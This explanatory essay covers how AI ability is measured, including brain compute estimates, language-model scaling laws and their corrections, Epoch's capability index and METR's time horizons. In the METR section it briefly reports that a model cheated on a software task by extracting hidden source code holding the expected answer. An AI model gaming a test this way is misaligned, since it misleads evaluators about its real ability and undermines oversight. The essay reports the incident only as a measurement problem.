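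The number of digits also matters. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and less than a tenth as many on 64-bit numbers. Anyone converting bits to FLOP has to choose a number format first. Carlsmith cites a 1996 calculation by Robert Freitas that put the brain at about 10¹⁴ bits per second. Freitas divided by 64 because the largest supercomputers used 64-bit numbers, and got roughly 10¹² FLOP/s. Dividing by 8 would have made his estimate eight times as high.

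The way a machine's parts are organized affects how many operations a job takes. Marblestone notes that the brain keeps long-term memory and computation in the same place. A conventional computer separates them, so it may need many extra operations to find, fetch and update a stored value. He also suggests that much of the brain's hardware might be devoted to storing and looking up memories, which would make it hard to separate a count of operations from an estimate of memory.

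Artificial neural networks don't remove this difference. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the science historian Matthew Cobb says that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all." This makes it risky to treat one artificial unit as one neuron, though the different wiring doesn't stop a network from doing the same tasks.

### A microprocessor as a test case

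Better recordings of the brain may not settle how much computation it does. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) tested the methods neuroscientists would use to find out on a simulated MOS 6502, a 1970s microprocessor whose workings engineers fully understand, as it ran three video games. According to Neuro4ML, a course on neuroscience for machine-learning researchers, they had a map of how every transistor connects to the others, like the wiring diagrams neuroscientists make of brains. The chip should also have been easier to study than a brain, because its transistors always respond in the same way and the researchers could observe or alter any of them.

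One of their methods imitated studies of brain damage by disabling transistors one at a time and checking which games still worked. According to a description quoted in a blog post, *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017), some transistors were necessary for every game, and about half seemed to make no difference. Perhaps 3 percent mattered only for particular games, and disabling some of these stopped only Donkey Kong.

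Those transistors carry out simple steps, such as parts of an addition, that any program could use. A neuroscientist might wrongly conclude that they are specialized for playing Donkey Kong, when the game is in the program. Carlsmith reports that Jonas and Kording concluded that their methods found interesting structure but didn't meaningfully describe how the chip processes information.

According to the blog post, neuroscience is indeed far from fully explaining how brains produce behavior, but many people oversell the experiment. A brain is not a general-purpose chip running someone else's program, and damage to some regions reliably impairs particular abilities, such as speech. The methods may therefore work better on brains than on the 6502, though they failed on the chip under nearly ideal conditions. Carlsmith adds that artificial neural networks are also hard to interpret, even though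 researchers can inspect every number inside them.

Someone who doesn't know how a system works may count its operations at the wrong level. Carlsmith describes one attempt to simulate the 6502 microprocessor transistor by transistor. The simulated chip ran at about 1,000 ticks per second on a computer running at about a billion, so each simulated tick took about a million ticks of the real machine. A program that reproduced only what the chip's instructions do would need far less computation. An operation count can also be too low. If a model leaves out something that the brain's abilities depend on, its FLOP/s figure will be too low, however carefully someone has counted the spikes.

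### Operations and intelligence

An estimate such as 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is therefore a rough judgment about how much arithmetic would be enough, if the chosen models of the brain include what matters and the computer has suitable software and memory. A machine of that speed that did everything a person can do would prove that the figure was high enough, but a machine's failure would not prove it too low, because the software might be at fault.

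The operation count can't measure the brain's intelligence, because either can change without a similar change in the other. During an epileptic seizure, many neurons fire more than usual, so a count based on spikes may rise while the person can do less. Learning chess can greatly improve someone's play without a matching increase in spikes.

Counting neurons instead of spikes doesn't help. Slate criticizes a *New York Times* article for likening the complexity of TrueNorth, an IBM chip with a million artificial "neurons", to that of a bee's brain. The bee has roughly as many neurons, but each is far more complex than one of IBM's. The neurobiologist Paul Roossin similarly argues that the worm *C. elegans* learns and behaves in quite elaborate ways with 302 neurons, while an artificial network of 302 units can hardly do anything.

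Patients with missing brain tissue provide more direct evidence. The cerebellum contains about 80 percent of the brain's neurons, but Carlsmith cites reports of people who were born without a cerebellum and whose intelligence was only mildly affected, if at all. Other researchers dispute some of these reports, and many such patients have trouble with movement. A count by mass would give the cerebellum much less weight, since it accounts for only about 10 percent of the brain's mass.

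Carlsmith also cites a 2004 study by Pulsifer and colleagues of 71 patients who had half of the brain removed or disconnected to treat severe epilepsy. Of the 53 patients whose IQ was compared before and after surgery, 34 changed by less than 15 points. The affected half had probably been working badly before the operation, so losing it may have harmed these patients less than it would harm a healthy person. Still, the surgery would have sharply reduced an operation count based on the number of working neurons or synapses, without a similar drop in IQ for most of these patients.

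## How prediction error falls as training compute grows

Developers can train a language model with ten times as much compute and see how much more it can do, though nobody can run a comparable experiment on a brain. The result they measure most precisely is the *loss*, a model's average error in predicting the next token.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 50 percent gives a loss of 0.69, 10 percent gives 2.30, and 100 percent gives 0, so a lower loss means a better prediction. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates the average loss to the size of the model, the amount of training text and the training compute.

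### Fitting the curve

To find a scaling law, researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and record each model's final loss. They choose a formula and adjust its constants until its predictions are as close as possible to the recorded losses. They can then extrapolate to a model larger than any they have trained. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed a formula that is still in wide use:

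L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ.

L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, since nobody can foresee every word of a text. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from its limited training. A and B set the size of these two terms, while the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

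A computer that fits five constants at once by improving them step by step can get stuck on a mediocre set. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which starts the fit from 4,500 different combinations of values and keeps the best result.

### Two scaling laws and a correction

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had found a simpler relation. In their experiments, the loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, across eight orders of magnitude of compute. This is a *power law*, in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Here, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 0.89. The formula has no floor like E, but they noted that the improvement must flatten out before the loss reaches zero.

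They also concluded that developers should use most of any extra compute to train larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Many developers did roughly this. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens of text.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded instead that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. They traced part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for lowering it in all their models, so the losses they recorded partway through a run were higher than a shorter run would have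 reached with a schedule matched to its length.

To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with about as much compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had only 70 billion parameters but trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it scored 67.5 percent, more than 7 points above Gopher. So compute alone doesn't determine the loss or the test scores, even when the training method is broadly the same.

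*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A smaller model trained on more tokens takes less compute to run. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, trained on nearly 39 tokens per parameter.

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 training runs from the positions and colors of dots in a published chart, and found that the formula fitted them badly. This was partly because Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, and partly because their fitting program had stopped too early, which they confirmed.

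| | E | A | a | B | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.35 | 2,085.4 | 0.37 |

The correction supports the advice to scale parameters and tokens together. The new constants imply that the best ratio at Chinchilla's scale is about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches how Chinchilla was trained. The old constants implied about 70.

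### A worked example

With the published constants, Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters give a size penalty of 406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34, or 0.083. Its 1.4 trillion training tokens give a training penalty of 410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28, or 0.163. Adding both penalties to the floor of 1.69 gives a predicted loss of 1.94. Each step in the table multiplies both parameters and tokens by about 3.16, which increases compute tenfold.

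| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 0.072 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 0.051 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.78 | 0.036 |

Each tenfold increase in training compute lowers the loss by about 0.7 times as much as the one before. Loss is therefore not linear in compute, since the second increase adds ten times as many operations as the first but lowers the loss by less.

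Each equal reduction in loss therefore requires a larger multiple of compute than the last. Starting from Chinchilla, lowering the loss by 0.05 takes about 4.5 times the compute. The next 0.05 takes a further factor of 7, the third a factor of 16, and the fourth a factor of about 135. No amount of compute could achieve a fifth reduction, because it would take the loss below the floor.

The corrected constants give a curve of the same kind, but Chinchilla's predicted loss becomes 1.97, and ten times the compute lowers it to 1.92. The two versions conflict more seriously at a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, where the published constants predict a loss slightly below the corrected floor. No model could reach that loss if the corrected constants are right.

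### Whether the laws still hold

Researchers still use these formulas, but recent work gives reasons to be cautious about long extrapolations. *Skaling* (2026) compares Hoffmann's formula with a newer one on several collections of training runs. On one collection, Hoffmann's formula explained 99.5 percent of the variation in loss among the runs used for fitting, but its average error was about three times as large for the runs farthest outside the fitted range as for runs inside it. When the fit used a smaller, L-shaped selection of runs, the error on the farthest runs increased by another factor of about four. The newer formula was mostly more accurate, so part of the problem is the exact form of Hoffmann's equation.

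The fitted constants also depend on the choice of training runs. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted Hoffmann's formula to two different selections of runs on Wikipedia text. One selection gave an A of about 4.3 million and the other gave 239. A larger exponent can offset a larger A over a limited range of model sizes, so two sets of constants can give nearly the same predictions for small models but different predictions for large ones.

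One safeguard is to fit the formula without the largest models and check whether it predicts their error. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) tests its fits this way and finds that starting with small runs and gradually allowing larger ones gives accurate predictions with less compute than choosing runs from the full range at once.

These results support the general claim that loss falls smoothly and with diminishing returns, but they give much less support to any particular prediction several orders of magnitude beyond the data.

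### A power law or a logarithm

Scaling laws describe loss as a power law in compute, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies loss by the same factor. In *Three Observations*, Altman cites these laws to support his claim that intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources spent on a model. As a claim about loss, this is wrong, because a logarithmic relationship would subtract the same amount from loss with every tenfold increase.

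Over a limited range, a power law can be hard to tell apart from a straight line in the logarithm of compute. Suppose a model's loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute grows a millionfold, roughly the range of Kaplan and colleagues' chart. The table compares a power law with exponent −0.05 to the straight line through the same two points.

| Compute, relative to the start | Loss under a power law | Loss under a logarithm |
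|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 10² | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 10⁴ | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 10⁶ | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 10⁹ | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 10¹² | 1.5 | 0 |

The curves differ by at most about 6 percent for increases in compute of up to a millionfold. Beyond that they diverge, and the logarithmic curve eventually falls below zero, which is impossible for a loss.

Defenders of the phrase can reply that intelligence isn't the same as loss. In the worked example, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss above the floor by about 0.71. If ability is measured by how many times a model has halved that part of its loss, it rises by about the same amount with each tenfold increase. The power law therefore makes ability on that scale very nearly the logarithm of compute.

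Test scores can also rise steadily with the logarithm of compute for a while. OpenAI's chart for o1, a model that works through problems at length before answering, shows its accuracy on a hard high-school mathematics contest rising in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of compute. The line must eventually flatten because no score can exceed 100 percent. This produces the S-shaped curve that the LessWrong post on compute and intelligence describes, which is close to straight only in the middle.

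However, test designers help to produce this shape. They choose questions that current models sometimes fail, and models then approach the maximum score, so almost any steady improvement would produce a roughly S-shaped curve. The curve alone doesn't show that ability itself is logarithmic, because that also depends on how much ability each point on the test represents.

### What further gains cost

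The philosopher Toby Ord thinks people are too impressed by scaling laws. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05, compute must grow as the 20th power of accuracy. Halving the loss therefore takes 20 doublings of compute, or about a million times as much. Ord told 80,000 Hours that developers had managed one such halving and could perhaps manage another, but that a third would probably be "game over".

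He makes the same point with OpenAI's models. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each brought a noticeable improvement, but each of the later two used about 70 times as much compute as the model before it. The scaling laws reliably predict such poor returns, which he argues people in most fields would take as a sign that an approach was scaling badly.

Ord's factor of a million depends on measuring accuracy by the whole loss, including the floor, which is the part that no model could remove. By Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, Chinchilla's loss could never halve, because half of it, 0.97, is far below the floor. Halving only the part above the floor would take about 100 times the compute with the published constants, and about 50 times with the corrected ones. Both increases are large, but they are much closer to the step from one GPT model to the next than to a factor of a million.

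The main reply to Ord is that a small change in loss can make a large difference to how useful a model is. Loss averages over every token, and most tokens matter little. Suppose that one token in a hundred decides whether a calculation comes out right, and that a model's probability of getting those tokens right rises from 10 to 90 percent. Its average loss falls by only 0.022, less than a third of what Chinchilla would gain from ten times the compute, but the model has gone from nearly useless to fairly reliable at each of those steps. A larger fall in loss can also make little difference to usefulness, if the model only gets better at predicting punctuation.

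Hoffmann's formula gives Gopher a loss of about 1.99, only 0.06 above Chinchilla's, but Chinchilla scored more than 7 points higher on MMLU.

Altman goes further and claims that the economic value of linear gains in intelligence is "super-exponential", so exponentially growing spending can still pay off. Ord accepts that real-world effects may scale much better than technical measures. But he was skeptical of the evidence when Ben West raised a similar argument from OpenAI in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026). OpenAI had published charts in which its compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year. Ord doubted that ten times the compute would bring in ten times the revenue, as it would if compute caused the revenue. He thought it more likely that growing revenue was paying for the compute.

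Ord is neutral on whether the scaling laws for loss will continue to hold, and his argument doesn't depend on them failing. A law can remain accurate after the next improvement has become too expensive to buy. A given improvement can also become cheaper. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, argues that the compute in these formulas is best understood as "logical compute", the work a model requires regardless of how a machine carries it out. The cost of ten times as much logical compute then depends on how efficient the hardware and software are, and better algorithms can reduce how much is needed.

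### Compression and test scores

The reply to Ord raises the question of how test scores change as loss falls. Some researchers study this through data compression. A program can use a model's predictions to store text in fewer bits by giving short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. A token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of one quarter takes 2. The average number of bits per token is the loss in different units, so Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 is about 2.8 bits per token. Because models divide text into tokens differently, researchers compare them by bits per character.

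*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared bits per character with benchmark scores for 31 public models. The 12 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, covered general knowledge, coding and mathematics. Average scores rose almost in a straight line as bits per character fell, with a correlation of −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect line. A model's average score typically differed from the line by about 3 points. The models came from different organizations and had different designs, so this is stronger evidence than a trend within one family of models.

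However, Huang and colleagues tested only base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained further to follow instructions. They used short passages and chose well-trained models, because weak models' scores are too erratic. The relation was much weaker when the text did not resemble the test, as when they compared mathematics scores with compression of ordinary web pages. They left one family of models out of the mathematics results because its training data probably included some of the test questions.

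Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* that earlier studies covered only a short, nearly straight piece of a curve. They tested models for writing code on a broader set of tasks and programming languages, and found that the logarithm of the score followed a straight line more closely than the score itself did, with a correlation of −0.956. Under this relation, each equal fall in bits per character multiplies the score by the same factor, so later falls add more points than earlier ones. This can't continue up to the maximum score, but within the tested range it fits the claim that small improvements in loss can matter a great deal.

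The relation is weaker still for models that have had extra training in reasoning. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 such models by their loss on general web text and by their scores on six difficult tests in science, mathematics and programming. The two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.36, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When they instead measured how well each model predicted the steps of written solutions to the test problems, giving more weight to the most informative tokens, the correlation with test scores rose to 0.81. A model's predictions can reveal much about its reasoning ability that its average loss on ordinary text does not.

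## Scales for AI ability and what their units mean

A claim that ability rises in proportion to compute, or to its logarithm, needs an ability scale with equal steps. A single benchmark can't provide one for long, because models that all score zero, or all get every question right, may still differ greatly in ability. Researchers have therefore tried combining many benchmarks into one index, and measuring a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete take people.

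### An index built from many benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They give each model one number for its capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The expected score is then

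score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)).

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, and the benchmark's slope controls how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, for example, a model with a capability of 1.60 should score 23 percent and one with 2.65 should score 88 percent.

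A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the expected scores as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The method can still compare two models with no benchmark in common if a third model shares a benchmark with each. The researchers left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because so few scores allow only a rough comparison with the other models.

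The scores are data, but the scale's zero and unit are conventions. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the expected scores unchanged, and so does halving all the capabilities and difficulties while doubling the slopes. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, to 0 and its slope to 1.

On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which is 66 percent higher. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. That puts GPT-4 at about 125, so GPT-5's score is only 20 percent higher. The percentage depends on the choice of scale, so it doesn't measure how much more capable GPT-5 is. The relative sizes of the gaps between models stay the same, and OpenAI's o1-mini is about halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on either version. The index is therefore at best an interval scale,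 like Celsius.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their ability in human working time. Its best-known measure is the 50 percent time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate.

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of their successful attempts, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses estimates. Models attempt the same tasks several times each, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models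 usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

METR (2026) gives the formula in a March post on its modelling choices:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)).

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the model's 50 percent horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that best fit each model's successes and failures. The formula has the same form as the ECI formula, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. But METR measures a task's difficulty mostly by timing people, while Ho and colleagues infer a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores.

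The same curve gives the horizon for other success rates. The 80 percent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For a model with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours, that is 3 hours if β is 1 and about 70 minutes if β is 0.6.

The time a task takes people is an imperfect guide to how difficult it is for AI. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

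### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

METR's estimate was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. But Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. To set lower and upper limits on a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so few were left to set an upper limit.

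METR had tried to prevent this in January by expanding its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raising the number that take people 8 hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Only five take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

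The analysis itself adds uncertainty. According to METR's March post, crediting Opus 4.6 with every task shorter than 15 minutes, including those it failed, lowers its horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though this only improves its results. When a model fails some trivial tasks but solves some very long ones, the formula fits a shallow curve that drops to 50 percent success only at long task lengths. Without the trivial failures, the curve is steeper and drops to 50 percent at a shorter task length. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers the estimate further, to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mostly because of a handful of tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well.

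The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Because the longest recorded times are the most likely to be overestimates, this noise probably inflates the longest horizons.

Cheating caused a bigger problem in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The Decoder reports that the model's time horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR treats such attempts. According to The Decoder, METR considers none of these values reliable.

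### The same progress on two scales

Ho and colleagues looked for a way to convert their capability scores into time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60 percent of the models that METR had measured and kept the rest to check it. The result was

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58),

with an R² of 0.85, which means that capability accounts for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Of the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same exercise, the median R² was 0.62, so the combined index was usually the better guide.

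For GPT-4, the formula gives exp(3.69 × 1.60 − 4.58) = exp(1.32), or 3.8 minutes. For GPT-5 it gives exp(5.20), or 181 minutes.

| Model | Capability | Horizon from the formula | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 3.8 minutes | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 minutes | 40 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 3 hours |

The formula comes from data of this kind, so the close match is not an independent test of it. The table does show how different the same progress looks on the two scales. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the capability index rises by 1.05 points while the horizon grows 48-fold. Each 0.19-point increase doubles the horizon, whatever the starting score. Ho and colleagues measured a gain of 0.55 points a year for leading models. At that rate, the index rises linearly and the horizon doubles about every four months.

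Ability appears to grow exponentially when measured by horizons and steadily when measured by the index. The data don't determine which description is right, because each scale is a mathematical transformation of the other.

Minutes have a true zero, so one time horizon can be twice another, but that doesn't mean the model with the longer horizon is twice as able. METR estimated a horizon of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to the horizon, that one update would have added more ability than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

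This is probably because the time people need tends to multiply as problems get harder for them. A professor might solve in one minute a problem that takes a student an hour, but few people would call the professor sixty times as intelligent. The logarithm of the horizon may therefore be closer to what we mean by ability. Task lengths also depend on who does the tasks. METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long experts take, because the people it hires know much less about a task than someone who does similar work every day.

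Plain minutes may be a good unit for economic questions. Employers pay for labor by the hour, so a model that can take on tasks twice as long might be worth about twice as much. But METR warns that a model with an 8-hour horizon can't necessarily do 8 hours of a professional's normal work, which is less clearly specified than METR's tasks and often involves other people.

The horizon may also contain less information than its unit suggests. *How to game the METR plot* argues that it might add little to accuracy, the share of tasks a model gets right. Since METR gives nearly all models the same tasks, a model that solves more of them will usually have a longer horizon. The essay also notes that the best models in 2025 had horizons of 1 to 4 hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks.

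### Where equal steps come from

The logarithm of the horizon and the ECI agree fairly well, but this doesn't establish that equal steps on either scale reflect equal gains in ability. The size of the ECI's steps depends on the choice of a sigmoid, and the benchmarks don't require that curve.

If four models score 50, 73, 88 and 95 percent on a benchmark with a slope of 1, the sigmoid spaces them one point of capability apart. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 percent, which makes the gap between the first two models about three times the gap between the last two. Both fit the data about equally well, with an R² of 0.86 for the sigmoid and 0.87 for the straight line.

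This choice may not matter much to the overall trend, because most models score in the middle on at least some benchmarks, where the sigmoid is nearly straight. The more serious problem is that both versions assume that all the benchmarks follow curves of the same shape, differing only in position and slope. If the top of the capability scale were stretched so that every gap above 2 doubled, and each benchmark's curve could stretch with it, every expected score would stay the same. Only the assumption of a common shape rules this out. Without it, the scores can rank models but can't establish how far apart they are.

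The choice of benchmarks is another weakness. Designers write tests that can distinguish between current AI models, so the scale changes along with the models it measures. If progress slowed but new benchmarks picked up smaller and smaller differences, scores on them could keep climbing at the old pace. The statistical model can correct for this through each benchmark's slope, but only if the curves have a common shape.

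Ho and colleagues found that AI capability rose by 0.35 points a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. METR's time horizons also began to grow faster that year. Two measures that agree are normally better evidence of faster progress than one, but these two may have become more sensitive to the same kind of improvement at about the same time. Many of the benchmarks that appeared around then tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as developers were starting to train models specifically to reason. METR's task set likewise moves from very short tasks to longer ones that require many steps.

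Ho and colleagues also ran their test for acceleration on artificial data that contained none. The test gave false positives 38 percent of the time on average, and they recommend using it only alongside other evidence.

The same issue affects a November 2026 estimate by METR, reported by Thomas in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate compares points per year on a capability index that Anthropic built from several tests. If an index rises by 15 points in one year and 30 in the next, its rate of increase has doubled, but ability has grown twice as fast only if the later points represent as much ability as the earlier ones.

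People's impressions can't easily settle whether a point means the same thing across the scale. Ho and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 scored about 0.6 points above GPT-3 and GPT-5 about 1.0 above GPT-4, yet many users were more impressed by the step to GPT-4. The researchers suggest that the models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later step feel smaller, and that their scores for older models are less reliable. Both explanations are plausible, but it is also plausible that a one-point gain near GPT-5 brings less of what users care about than a one-point gain near GPT-3.

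### What the index can still do

Rankings remain valid despite all these objections. If one model beats another on most of a wide range of tests, it is probably the better model, whatever the size of the gap. Ho and colleagues find that their ranking broadly matches what users report. For instance, it places GPT-5 above o3.

The ECI's formula also did well in cross-validation, in which researchers fit a formula to part of the data and test how well it predicts the rest. Converting the index to METR's horizons worked too, although the horizons were not used to build it. One number per model could not predict these results if scores on different benchmarks had little in common.

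The trend also doesn't depend on a few particular tests. Ho and colleagues recalculated it 100 times, each time dropping some of the benchmarks at random, and the yearly gain stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 points in 95 percent of cases. They also checked whether developers had inflated the index by training for the tests they like to report. Capabilities were only 0.12 points higher on those tests than on others, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

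These results make the index useful for comparing models and predicting scores on similar tests, but they don't show that each step on it represents the same increase in ability. An unevenly stretched version of the scale, with the formula adjusted to match, would predict the same scores.

Measuring temperature once posed a similar problem. Mercury and alcohol don't expand in quite the same way, so thermometers filled with them give slightly different readings between the fixed points used to calibrate them. Physicists later defined temperature through thermodynamics, without relying on any particular liquid. No comparable theory exists for intelligence, but a forecaster can avoid the problem by predicting something specific, such as a score on a named test or the share of a company's code that AI writes.

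### One number for many abilities

Some critics object to using a single number even for ranking. Computers beat the best human chess players decades before they could hold a conversation, and later models wrote fluent essays but miscounted the letters in a word. A phrase such as "dog-level AI" suggests a combination of skills that no machine has ever had.

Even if machines acquire skills in a different order than animals or people do, a single score can describe their ability as long as models that do better on one test tend to do better on others. The ECI's success at predicting scores suggests that they largely do. Anthropic's Claude models are a partial exception, as they do better than the index predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, and several do worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Greg Burnham's analysis of almost the same data, cited by Ho and colleagues, found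 that two numbers explain most of the variation. The first resembles the ECI. Burnham named the second "Claudiness", and it is higher for models that are good at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* calls the objection in its title a quibble. It borrows a joke about whether a machine could ever be larger than a person. Size could mean height, weight or volume, so "human-level largeness" has no exact definition, but a machine can still plainly be bigger than any human. Likewise, AI could at some point exceed people in every way that matters, even if nobody can say exactly when. A commenter replied that AI systems will probably keep some weaknesses that look very foolish to us, however capable they become.

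The comparison with size works for a machine far beyond human ability, but forecasters usually want to know when AI will reach some threshold, and that date can depend heavily on which ability they choose. In a note on the limits of its time-horizon measure, METR (2026) reports that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. If both kinds of horizon double every four months, computer use is 21 to 27 months behind software tasks. METR puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes.

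Even within software, METR's tasks leave out much of ordinary work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, emphasizes that a program must be able to score every task, and that no task involves working with or against anyone else. He concludes that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, since success at long programming tasks is some evidence about programming jobs. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites data from inside OpenAI and Google suggesting that models manage far shorter tasks in real work than extrapolations from the graph imply.

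METR has begun to test less clear-cut work. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single average over all of these tasks would hide the gap between coding and judgment.

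### Steady improvement that looks like a jump

A test's scoring rule can also change the apparent shape of progress. Suppose a calculation has 20 steps, a model has the same chance of getting each one right, and a single mistake makes the answer wrong. The chance of a correct answer is then the accuracy per step raised to the 20th power.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of a correct final answer |
|---|---|
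| 70% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 85% | 3.9% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A test that gave credit for each step would show a gradual rise from 80 to 95 percent, while one that counted only final answers would show a rise from about 1 percent to 36. The number of questions matters too. At 70 percent accuracy per step, a model would most likely get nothing right on a test of 100 such problems, and researchers might conclude that it had no ability.

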